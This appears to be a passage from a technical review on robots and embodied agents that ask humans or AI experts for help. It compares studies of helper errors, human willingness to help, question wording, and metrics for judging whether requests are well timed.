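The sum covers all the wrong moves. If the only wrong moves are doorways 30 and 120 degrees away from the correct one, and the formula measures angles in radians, the helper picks the 30-degree doorway in 83% of its mistakes.

The table shows the results in unseen buildings for the agent with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and the agent with a learned ask action and a penalty of 0.1.

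| Wrong answers | Threshold agent, success | Questions per task | Learned agent, success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 74.3% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 30% | 61.9% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 3.55 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

Chi and colleagues describe these as errors at test time and mention no separate training for each error rate. The learned agent therefore seems to have coped with a less reliable helper than the one it trained with. It may have detected signs that it was off the route and asked again. The number of questions the threshold agent asked hardly changed, so wrong turns apparently did not make it less confident.

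The learned agent kept its success rate by asking far more questions. Over 100 tasks, a person who is wrong 40% of the time would have to answer 444 questions instead of 192, and about 178 of the answers would be wrong. The penalty for a question was small compared with the reward for success, so asking again was worthwhile for the agent, though a user might disagree.

The comparison also fixes the threshold at 0.5. A higher threshold would have made the threshold agent ask more often too, and might have recovered some of its losses. At an error rate of 10%, this agent was still slightly ahead and asked fewer questions. Even when 40% of the answers were wrong, it did better than the 47.1% it achieved without help.

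Asking again works well in this simulation partly because the program generates each mistake independently. A person who wrongly believes the bedroom is upstairs will probably send the agent upstairs every time it asks. Asking that person again would then help little, and the agent would need to ask someone else or check the answer against what it sees.

### Answers to a different question

A helper can also give true information that doesn't answer the question. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé tested this with what they call an uncooperative assistant, which gave one of the three kinds of help at random, regardless of what the agent requested.

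| | New starting room | New object type | Unseen building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Help of a random kind | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |
| Help of the requested kind | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |

The agent kept 78% to 89% of the benefit of help, depending on the test. It made 6.9 requests per task instead of 4.8, perhaps because it often had to repeat a request to get what it needed.

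This is a mild form of unhelpfulness, because the information was always accurate and all three kinds were useful at some point in most tasks. The team also trained this agent with the uncooperative assistant, so it had time to adapt. The experiment supports the team's claim that choosing the right request matters, but it gives little evidence of how an agent trained with a cooperative helper would react to someone who misunderstands it.

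### Training with a helper who is sometimes away

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the helper is absent. Their agent looks for an object in AI2-THOR kitchens and must stop within a metre of it, with the object in view. When the agent asks for help, the helper marks the object in the camera image if it is visible. The agent earns 10 points for success and loses 0.01 for every action, so asking a question carries the same penalty as turning the camera.

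The team trained one agent without a helper, one with a helper in every training run, one with a helper in 25% of runs, and one with a helper in 75%. The last two also received a signal indicating whether the helper was present. Training used ten kitchens and five types of object, such as apples and dish sponges. The tests added five new kitchens and two new types of object, cups and bread. The figures are success rates in percent.

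| Helper in training | Helper in test | Familiar kitchens and objects | New kitchens | New objects | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Absent | 35.2 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| 25% of runs | Absent | 40.6 | 23.1 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| 75% of runs | Absent | 33.9 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| Always | Absent | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 25% of runs | Present | 51.6 | 35.7 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| 75% of runs | Present | 72.1 | 50.1 | 24.8 | 8.6 |
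| Always | Present | 70.9 | 71.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |

The agent that always had help in training succeeded in only 4.8% of tasks in familiar kitchens when it worked alone, compared with 35.2% for the agent that had never had a helper. The agent trained with constant help had learned to rely on the marked image instead of learning to recognise the object.

Removing the helper from some training runs largely solved this problem in familiar kitchens. An agent that had help in a quarter of its training runs did 5 points better alone than one that never had help. The marked images may have helped it learn what the objects look like, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the paper gives no results from repeating the whole training process.

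The benefit was less consistent when the kitchen or the object was new. In new kitchens, this agent still did better than the one that never had help. With new objects it did only as well, and when both were new it did worse, completing 7.9% of tasks against 11.9%. Zhang and colleagues call the partly helped agents comparable to the unaided one because the largest drop was 5.2 percentage points. But that drop, from 11.9% to 6.7%, eliminates almost half of the successful tasks.

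Agents trained with only partial help also gained less from a helper in new kitchens. With the helper present, they succeeded in 50.1% and 35.7% of tasks there, compared with 71.4% for the agent that always had help in training. The best training therefore depends on how often someone will be available. If the test results carry over, the agent that always had help has the highest average success in new kitchens if a helper is present for more than about 44% of tasks. It would still fail almost every time it was alone, which may matter more to its owner than the average.

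The same study tested imperfect help by giving distorted outlines to the agent that had trained with exact ones. The team shrank the outlines by up to 40% in height or width and shifted their edges by up to five pixels, errors that a person circling something on a phone screen could easily make. Success fell from 70.9% to 58.8% in familiar kitchens with familiar objects and from 37.0% to 20.0% with new objects.

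An agent trained with only yes-or-no answers succeeded in 32.8% of tasks in familiar kitchens, slightly less than the agent without a helper. An agent trained with sentences giving the object's colour, rough distance and position in the image succeeded in 74.3%. Written answers also worked better than outlines for new objects (51.8% against 37.0%), but worse for familiar objects in new kitchens (63.2% against 71.4%).

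### Going to find someone

Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, studied office robots that need a person's help at a particular place, for example to push a lift button or make coffee in the kitchen. If nobody is there, the robot can wait for someone to pass or go to an occupied office and bring a person back.

Suppose someone passes the lift every six minutes on average and the nearest occupied office is a minute away. Fetching someone from that office takes about two minutes, which saves the robot four minutes, but it interrupts the person's work and makes them walk to the lift. The robot should fetch them only if the interruption counts for less than four minutes of the robot's time. Waiting becomes more attractive when the corridor is busier or the office is farther away.

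Rosenthal and Veloso asked potential helpers in a survey how far they would walk, when the robot could interrupt them and how often they would help. They used the answers in an algorithm that compares the available offices to limit both interruptions and task time. A shortest-path oracle includes none of these factors, so asking takes the same effort wherever the agent is, whereas an office robot may have to plan a second journey to ask for help.

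### People who are busy or unwilling

Someone standing next to the robot may still not help. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people refuse. In the study, 140 online participants played an IT administrator who walks around a virtual office repairing computers. A mail robot that was new to the building sometimes asked the participant to lead it to a room. Participants lost points if they were late for their next repair.

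Across 1,260 requests, the participants responded as follows:

| Response | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Led the robot to the right room | 29.3% |
| Clicked "Can't Help" | 21.3% |
| Ignored the robot | 45.3% |
| Helped wrongly or by mistake | 4.1% |

Two thirds of requests in this office brought no help, and when participants did try to help, about one attempt in eight went wrong, so the experiments with wrong answers cover the less common problem.

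The threshold agent in *Just Ask*, which was trained with an oracle, asked 1.99 questions per task and succeeded 80.7% of the time. If only 29.3% of its questions brought a correct answer, it would receive about 0.58 correct answers per task. With a threshold of 0.1, it received 0.56 and succeeded 56.2% of the time. As a rough estimate, its success rate in an office like this one might be closer to 56.2%, although it could limit the drop by asking again.

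Household users may be more willing to help, since someone who has sent a robot to fetch a mug wants it to succeed, while the participants gained nothing from helping this robot. But the participants only had to press a few keys. Nanavati and colleagues also cite earlier office research by Rosenthal in which 37% of occupants noticed a robot seeking help but did not interact with it.

The team varied how busy the participants were and how often the robot asked, then fitted this model to their responses:

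$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h + c_1 + c_2\,b + c_3\,b\,\rho$$

Here $h$ is the person's general helpfulness, which the robot cannot observe directly. The variable $b$ is the time a task needs divided by the time available, and $\rho$ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The data determine the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$.

People helped less when they were busier. The frequency of requests appears only in a product with $b$, so it has no effect on someone with free time, for whom $b$ is zero, and a larger effect on busier people. In this experiment, frequent requests mainly discouraged people who had other work to do, whereas earlier surveys had suggested that they make office workers less willing to help in general.

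Participants also differed greatly in their willingness to help. Some helped only in their free time, while others risked being late. One felt sorry for the robot because everyone has been new at work, and another thought that whoever was responsible for the robot should help it.

Nanavati and colleagues then built a robot that estimates each person's helpfulness from past encounters. It may ask a stranger partly to find out whether they are helpful, and it can avoid asking a helpful person who is busy. In a second user study, it performed about 1.5 times as well as robots that ignored either individual differences or the person's situation. It asked less often but received more help on average.

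The penalty for each request, described in the section on budgets, could include this information. If the penalty is fixed, it is the same for asking a colleague who is rushing to a meeting as for asking one who is making coffee. A robot could instead multiply the value of an answer by the chance of getting one, then subtract a larger penalty when the person is busy.

### Wording a request so that a person can act on it

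An oracle always understands what the agent wants, even when the request is only a signal, but a person may be willing to help and unsure what to do. *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues) describes a furniture-assembly robot that sometimes can't grasp a part. It might then say "Please hand me the white table leg near you," and it can continue alone once it has the leg.

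Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, developed a method for choosing such sentences. Robots that follow instructions usually start with a sentence and estimate which object or action it refers to. This method starts with the action the robot needs and looks for a sentence that would lead a person to carry it out. In simplified form, the robot chooses

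$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} P(\text{intended action} \mid \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a possible request and the probability comes from a model of how people interpret language.

Suppose two white table legs and one black one are on the floor, and the robot needs the only white leg near the person. If people choose at random among the objects that fit the request, "hand me the table leg" has a one in three chance of getting the right leg. "Hand me the white table leg" has a one in two chance, and adding "near you" leaves only the right one. If the robot made only a general call for help, the person would not know that it needs a leg.

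The team evaluated the method online and in a user study where people worked with the robot. The method's requests led to more effective help than fixed requests did. This result is relevant to both what a robot should ask for and how it should word the request. In *Just Ask*, the question "What should I do next?" works because the helper already knows the route. A person who has just walked into the room would have to work out the robot's problem before answering.

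### Questions that are easy to answer

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, but some questions are harder to answer correctly than others. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) tried to make questions both informative and easy to answer. Their system handles requests such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view.

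First, a vision-language model lists each candidate's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations. The program then calculates how much an answer about each attribute $a$ would reduce its uncertainty about the set of candidates $C$:

$$IG(a) = H(C) - H(C \mid a)$$

$H$ is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that VNLA used for the agent's moves. With four equally likely books, the entropy is 2 bits. If two are red, one is white and one is black, a question about colour removes 1.5 bits on average, because the answer "red" still leaves two books. A question about the title removes all 2 bits if the titles all differ, and a question about size removes nothing if the books are all the same size.

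When several attributes are equally informative, the program chooses the one people remember best. To identify it, the team showed pictures of objects to 1,200 survey participants, hid the pictures and asked them to rank the attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text came first for books, drinks and packaged treats, colour for cups and rubbish bins, and shape, by a narrow margin, for soft toys. Size came last for every type of object.

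The team then compared three ways of producing questions, all using Gemini 3.0 Pro. Crowdworkers answered the questions and ranked them by ease, with 1 as the easiest.

| Question | Target identified | Average rank for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes any question | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chooses one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Program chooses the attribute | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Questions that are easy to answer aren't always useful. People preferred the questions in the second row to those in the first, but their answers to the second row's questions identified the target less often. The second method asked, for instance, "Which color book would you like?", whereas the full system offered a choice of red, orange and white.

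The study does not show how much the memory survey contributed. No comparison uses information gain alone, so the program's advantage could come mainly from choosing an informative attribute and naming the options. Terashima and colleagues also allowed only one question, chose scenes where one question could be enough, and excluded objects that the model failed to detect.

Under these favourable conditions, 11.5% of the exchanges still failed to identify the right object. This figure includes both people's wrong answers and the model's misreadings of answers. KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of tasks. If the same share of its exchanges failed, its rate of correct plans could drop by up to 8 percentage points. This is only a rough indication of how much the assumption of correct answers might matter, because the two robots ask different questions.

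### Simulated people with realistic habits

Experiments with real people are slow, so recent studies often use language models to play them. PACT's ten simulated people have personality profiles, daily routines and memories of what they did before. He and colleagues took this method from an earlier system, COOPERA, and report how well its simulated people resemble real ones:

- A classifier could tell which simulated person had produced a set of intentions 99.5% of the time, and a set of tasks 83.0% of the time.
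- Real participants recognised the same simulated person across different behaviour 76.4% of the time, and matched behaviour to a description of the person's traits 71.2% of the time.
- When a simulated person had a real participant's profile, their daily intentions had a similarity score of 0.81 on one measure. The score was 0.55 with a generic prompt and 0.52 with someone else's profile.

These checks provide evidence that the simulated people have distinct and fairly realistic habits, but they do not test how the people answer questions, which matters more for a robot that asks for help. The simulated person is an oracle who always knows what they want, understands the robot's question and answers it correctly.

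ESearch-R1's simulated user is less idealised in one respect, since repeated questions make a useful answer less likely. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, described earlier, provides the best direct evidence that simulated answers can stand in for real ones. An agent did about as well with help from people as with help from a simulated helper. However, those people had agreed to answer questions, so the comparison does not cover refusals, which were common in the virtual office.

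### An AI model as the expert

If people are often unavailable, another AI system might take over some of their work. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EQC* with a two-armed robot that folds clothes. Their method, Equilibrium Energy Control (EqC), lets the robot detect when it needs an expert and learn from what the expert does.

The robot plans a short sequence of movements by starting with random ones and improving them in several steps. A network scores each version, and the robot changes the movements in whatever direction raises the score. Training on demonstrations also establishes how much the score should rise over the rest of the process. The robot compares this with the actual rise:

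$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left|\frac{E(\hat{x}) - E(x_k)}{D} - C(\tau_k)\right|$$

$E$ is the score, $x_k$ is the planned sequence after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $\hat{x}$ is the final sequence. $D$ is the squared distance between the first and final sequences, and $C(\tau_k)$ is the expected remaining rise when the plan has covered a fraction $\tau_k$ of that distance. A large $U$ suggests that the situation differs from the demonstrations. The robot stops and calls the expert when $U$ exceeds 0.2 in three consecutive plans.

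In the first experiments, the experts were people. After each round, the team added the experts' recoveries to the training data and retrained the robot. For comparison, skilled operators watched the same kind of robot and decided for themselves when to step in. Both versions began with the same 18 demonstrations and received the same number of recoveries. The figures are average success rates over three runs.

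| Task | Recoveries | Operators decided when to help | Robot called for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 58.3% | 96.7% |
| Folding a garment | 12 | 55.0% | 98.3% |

People can be fallible judges of when a robot needs help, even if they are good at helping. Experienced operators who watched recorded runs sometimes wanted to step in when the robot was about to recover alone, and sometimes preferred to wait when it was about to fail. They could see the garment but could not tell whether the robot's policy could deal with it.

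Zhang and colleagues then replaced the human expert with GPT-6 Astra on the folding task. The robot again started with 18 demonstrations and succeeded in 30% of tests. After training on six of Astra's recoveries, it folded the garment without help in all 20 tests. With six recoveries from people, the three earlier runs had reached 45%, 60% and 80%. Astra's recoveries may have been easier to learn from because Astra used prepared control scripts to carry them out, but one run is not enough to show that it was the better teacher.

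Astra also needed a lot of preparation. It studied the original demonstrations, wrote a program to control the arms and practised complete folds on the physical robot until it succeeded almost every time. It then practised taking over halfway through, because the robot might call for help with one sleeve already folded. The team collected the six recoveries only after this practice. The experiment therefore shows only that an AI model can replace a human expert on a task it has already mastered, not that a robot can call one for help with any task.

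Such an expert suits a robot that knows what to do but can't do it, rather than one that doesn't know which of two cups someone wants.

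## Measuring whether requests were well timed

Almost any help raises an agent's success rate. In unseen buildings, asking for help at random steps made VNLA's agent almost four times as successful as not asking, so good timing explains only part of the gain from its learned help-request policy. To test the timing itself, researchers need a matched-frequency baseline, an agent that asks equally often but at arbitrary moments.

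### A strict baseline

The strictest baseline of this kind comes from the study with three kinds of request. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé gave a rule-based agent the same navigation policy as their learned agent, then had it follow four rules:

- It asks about the goal first, as the learned policy does.
- Each type of action has a limit, tuned so that the agent's average count matches the learned policy's. A limit of 1.7 subgoal requests means two in 70% of tasks and one in the rest.
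- Until it has used up its subgoal requests, it can't end more targets than it has requested subgoals. Otherwise, a random choice could end the task almost immediately.
- When no other rule applies, it picks at random from the available actions.

The learned agent and the random agent made nearly the same number of requests. Both asked for 1.7 subgoals per task, and one asked about its location 2.0 times while the other asked 2.1 times. In unseen buildings, the random agent succeeded on 12.7% of tasks, 7.1 points below the learned agent. The gap was 7.0 points when the agents started from a new room and 9.7 points with new types of object.

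This test is hard to pass because the random agent already asks about the goal at the best moment. The authors attribute the remaining difference to where the agents made their other requests. However, according to their results table, the navigation policy decides when the rule-based agents stop, whereas the learned policy decides for itself. Some of the 7.1-point lead could therefore come from better stopping.

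### How much of the gain comes from timing

If $S$ is the success rate, the share of the gain that timing adds is

$$\frac{S_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{learned}} - S_{\text{no help}}}$$

The table applies this to three studies in unseen buildings. Success rates are in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Study | No help | Random requests | Learned requests | Total gain | Gain from timing | Share |
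|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNLA | 6.36 | 25.05 | 34.50 | 28.14 | 9.45 | 34% |
| HANNA | 8.10 | 37.05 | 47.45 | 39.35 | 10.40 | 26% |
| Three kinds of request | 3.0 | 12.7 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 7.1 | 42% |

Most of the gain in each study came from having help at all rather than from its timing, which mattered even less in some familiar buildings. In the study with three kinds of request, timing accounted for 17% of the gain when the agent started from a new room and 16% with new types of object. In HANNA's seen buildings, it accounted for 8%.

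These shares are rough estimates. HANNA's random policy asked more often than the learned one, which probably understates the value of timing, but it was also trained with a weaker penalty for repeated mistakes, which may overstate that value. The corrected HANNA results give almost the same share, 25%.

In VNLA, Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate navigator with each help-request policy, so the 9.45-point difference is not due to timing alone. The two policies also had the same request budget but may not have made the same number of requests. If the random policy schedules a request for step 18 and the agent stops at step 12, that request never happens.

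The share of the gain attributed to timing also depends on the baseline. If the VNLA comparison used the agent that makes all its allowed requests at the start, that share would be 52% instead of 34%. Researchers should therefore compare a learned policy with the best simple schedule they can find.

The shares also don't show which policy has the best timing, because the tasks and the help differ between studies. The study with the largest share, 42%, has the smallest gain from timing in percentage points. Its share is large partly because the agent gained little from help overall.

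### What request counts leave out

The simplest measure is the share of actions that are requests. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) aims for a navigating agent to succeed while a human takes only a small share of all actions. An agent could lower this share by wandering. If a person makes 10 moves and the agent makes 30, the human share is 25%. If the agent then walks in circles for another 60 moves, the human share falls to 10%.

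The share of actions that are requests also depends on what counts as an action. Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé say that a quarter of their agent's actions were requests, but their results list 4.8 requests and 11.1 moves, which would make the share 30%. The lower figure probably also includes the agent's decisions to end a target as actions.

Requests per task are closer to what a person experiences than requests per step, but an agent that gives up early will make few of them. Policies with the same rate per step can also differ in requests per task. HANNA's random policy asked with a probability of 0.2 per step, which matched the learned policy's average rate, but it made one more request per task, probably because its runs were longer. Both measures count a yes-or-no question the same as a five-minute takeover.

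A curve of success against requests is more informative than a result at a single request rate because it shows what each policy achieves at several rates and how much help each needs to reach the same success. In Ask4Help, for example, random handovers needed more than twice as much expert help as the learned policy to pass 90% success.

A curve of success against ask rate for the learned policy alone may only show that more help leads to more success, so it should be compared with the curve for a policy that asks at random moments. For PACT, He and colleagues plot task accuracy against ask rate, but their "Random" baseline accepts possible intentions and tasks at random rather than asking at random moments, so it can't test PACT's timing.

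### The hidden price in clarification utility

He and colleagues also combine accuracy and questions in a single score, clarification utility:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that never asks and helps correctly in 60% of steps scores 0.60. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right scores 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. The score therefore ranks the robot that is wrong 40% of the time above the one that makes no mistakes. Some users would agree with that ranking, but someone who relies on the robot to bring the right medicine would not.

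The score does reward good timing when accuracy is equal. If the first robot asked only at the 40% of steps where it would have been wrong, it would also reach 100% accuracy, and its score would be 1/1.4, or 0.71.

The price of a question follows from the formula. Suppose a robot has been correct in $C$ steps, and $N$ is its number of steps plus its number of questions, so that $U = C/N$. Asking $\Delta K$ more questions to gain $\Delta C$ more correct steps raises the score only if

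$$\frac{C + \Delta C}{N + \Delta K} > \frac{C}{N}, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta K} > U$$

Each extra question must therefore add more correct steps than the robot's current score, which means more than 0.3 at a score of 0.3 and more than 0.6 at a score of 0.6. This requirement rises as the robot improves, although each question takes just as much of the person's time.

The score's penalty for a question can conflict with the reward that trains PACT. With a training penalty of 0.2 per question, asking earns more expected reward whenever the robot is less than 60% sure. But if the robot's utility is 0.6 and an answer guarantees the right action, a question raises the score only when the robot is less than 40% sure. The training penalty would have to be 0.8 for the two thresholds to match.

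He and colleagues acknowledge that every question carries the same penalty in this score, and they derive how much accuracy has to rise to justify more questions. They don't explain why that trade-off is the right one. In their tests, a version that prompted the model to reason about its uncertainty had high utility on several later days despite lower average task accuracy than the best learned versions. They also describe the ask rate in two ways, as questions per step and as the share of steps with a question. These differ when the robot asks about both the intention and the task in one step.

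### Other combined scores

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar ratio for groups of robots that share human supervisors. This ratio, called return on human effort, is the fleet's average performance normalized by the amount of human effort, and *IIFL* (2023) uses the same definition. The best Fleet-DAgger method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. A higher score can come from better robot performance or less human effort, so the two also need to be reported separately.

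*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores questions by comparing them with a list of facts the agent lacks. Precision is the share of questions that address a missing fact, and recall is the share of missing facts that the questions resolve. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

When three facts are missing, an agent that resolves all three but asks 50 questions, only three of them relevant, scores 0.11. An agent that asks one relevant question and resolves one fact scores 0.50.

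Ask-F1 would suit a robot that has to find out which cup someone wants, because the designer knows what the instruction leaves out. It is harder to apply to a lost robot, since the help the robot needs depends on where its own policy will fail. Ask-F1 also ignores timing within the task, so a question about the cup would count the same whether the robot asked it before setting off or after delivering the wrong one.

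### Repeated, needless and uninformative requests

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang and colleagues judged individual requests by how much they reduced uncertainty about the target's location. At the start of a task, their program gives every possible position $p$ a likelihood $\Phi_p$ of 1. It then lowers the likelihood of positions the agent has looked at without finding the object, most strongly within a metre. The uncertainty is

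$$\lambda = \sum_p \Phi_p - \max_p \Phi_p$$

which reaches zero when only one position is left. The team then counted three kinds of poor request:

- **Repeated:** the agent asks again without having received any new information.
- **Needless:** the uncertainty is already below 10% of its starting value.
- **Uninformative:** the answer lowers the uncertainty by less than 2.0, about a tenth of what an average action achieved for the agent without a helper.

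The table shows the results with the helper present. The last three columns are percentages of requests, and one request can count in more than one column.

| Helper in training | Test | Requests, % of actions | Repeated | Needless | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Familiar kitchens and objects | 34.9 | 0.3 | 57.8 | 80.3 |
| 75% of runs | Familiar kitchens and objects | 23.1 | 5.4 | 75.4 | 78.9 |
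| 25% of runs | Familiar kitchens and objects | 15.6 | 14.3 | 86.0 | 93.6 |
| Always | Both new | 24.6 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 81.2 |
| 75% of runs | Both new | 16.2 | 5.1 | 70.1 | 83.4 |
| 25% of runs | Both new | 13.5 | 11.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent trained with constant help asked most often but used its requests best. The evidence clearly supports this for repeated requests, which the agent almost never made. It is less consistent for the other two kinds, since the agent trained with help in 75% of runs made slightly fewer uninformative requests in familiar kitchens.

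The percentages also don't show how many poor requests a person would have to answer. In familiar kitchens, a smaller share of requests were needless for the agent trained with constant help than for the agent trained with help in a quarter of its runs. But needless requests made up about 20% of the first agent's actions and 13% of the second's.

Average information per request can also be misleading. For the agent with constant help, a request in familiar kitchens lowered uncertainty by 22.2 on average, compared with 15.6 for a movement, but 80.3% of its requests lowered it by less than 2.0. If the average covers all requests, the others must have lowered it by an average of more than 100, so about a fifth of the requests provided nearly all the information.

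The remaining answers were not necessarily wasted. The paper notes that the measure assumes perfect memory, which the agent may not have. After seeing an apple marked in the image, an ideal observer would know where it is, but this agent may need the mark again as it walks towards the apple. Only a test that withheld these answers would show which ones the agent needed, since the counts show only what an ideal observer could have done without.

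### Replaying the same moment

Progress after a request doesn't prove that the request helped, because the agent might have recovered alone. Jiang and colleagues checked this in simulation by running each of 40 randomly chosen robot states twice, once with a human-style intervention and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

This is good evidence that the interventions helped, but testing at random states does not show whether the robot asked at the right times. To test that, the team could compare the benefit of help at moments when the policy asked with its benefit at moments when it did not. If the requests were well timed, help should have a larger benefit when the policy asked.

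Without such a comparison, the measures from the team's study with real operators are harder to interpret. Progress per alert, the explored area divided by the number of alerts, was 73.1 square metres with the learned policy and 49.8 with the fixed rule. But in the sessions without alerts, the robot explored an average of 569 square metres, so a policy that raised a single useless alert could have scored 569.

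With the learned policy, 63% of alerts led to an intervention and then progress, compared with 47% with the fixed rule. Progress counted if it came before the next alert. The learned policy's alerts were about 56 seconds apart on average, against 35 with the fixed rule, so each had more time to count as a success.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of timing by giving software agents the same missing information at different points in a task. The agents could not ask for it themselves, so their ability to notice that it was missing did not affect the result. The table gives the probability, on a set of tool-use tasks, that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

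| Missing information | Never given | At 10% of the task | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Information about the goal was far more useful early on, and agents that received information about the data late were less successful than agents that received none. The samples are small. The paper's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is also too strong, because information about missing rules in its coding tasks still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through (0.68 against 0.56).

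Researchers could run the same experiment with a robot looking for a particular mug, because the mug's description stays the same throughout the task. Route directions would be harder to test this way, since the right directions change as the robot moves.

### What a sound report contains

A study of an agent that can ask for help should report the agent's success without help, with the learned policy, and with random requests, using the same navigator throughout. The random policy should match the learned one in the number and type of requests per task. If the learned policy has an adjustable threshold or penalty for asking, the study should report results for both policies at several settings, separately for seen and unseen buildings.

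Evaluations should report request counts separately for successful and failed tasks, along with how long people took to answer. If they use a combined score, they should state how much it penalizes each question and show whether the ranking changes under other penalties.

Researchers should also train each agent several times. VNLA's results have narrow 95% confidence intervals, but the interval for the agent that never asks has zero width. The repeated tests therefore seem to have reused a single trained copy of each agent, so the intervals don't measure how much results would vary across training runs.

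When people provide the help, evaluations need to measure their workload separately from usefulness ratings. In Jiang and colleagues' study, participants rated the alerts almost equally useful with the learned policy and the fixed rule (5.29 and 5.21), but their workload was lower with the learned policy.
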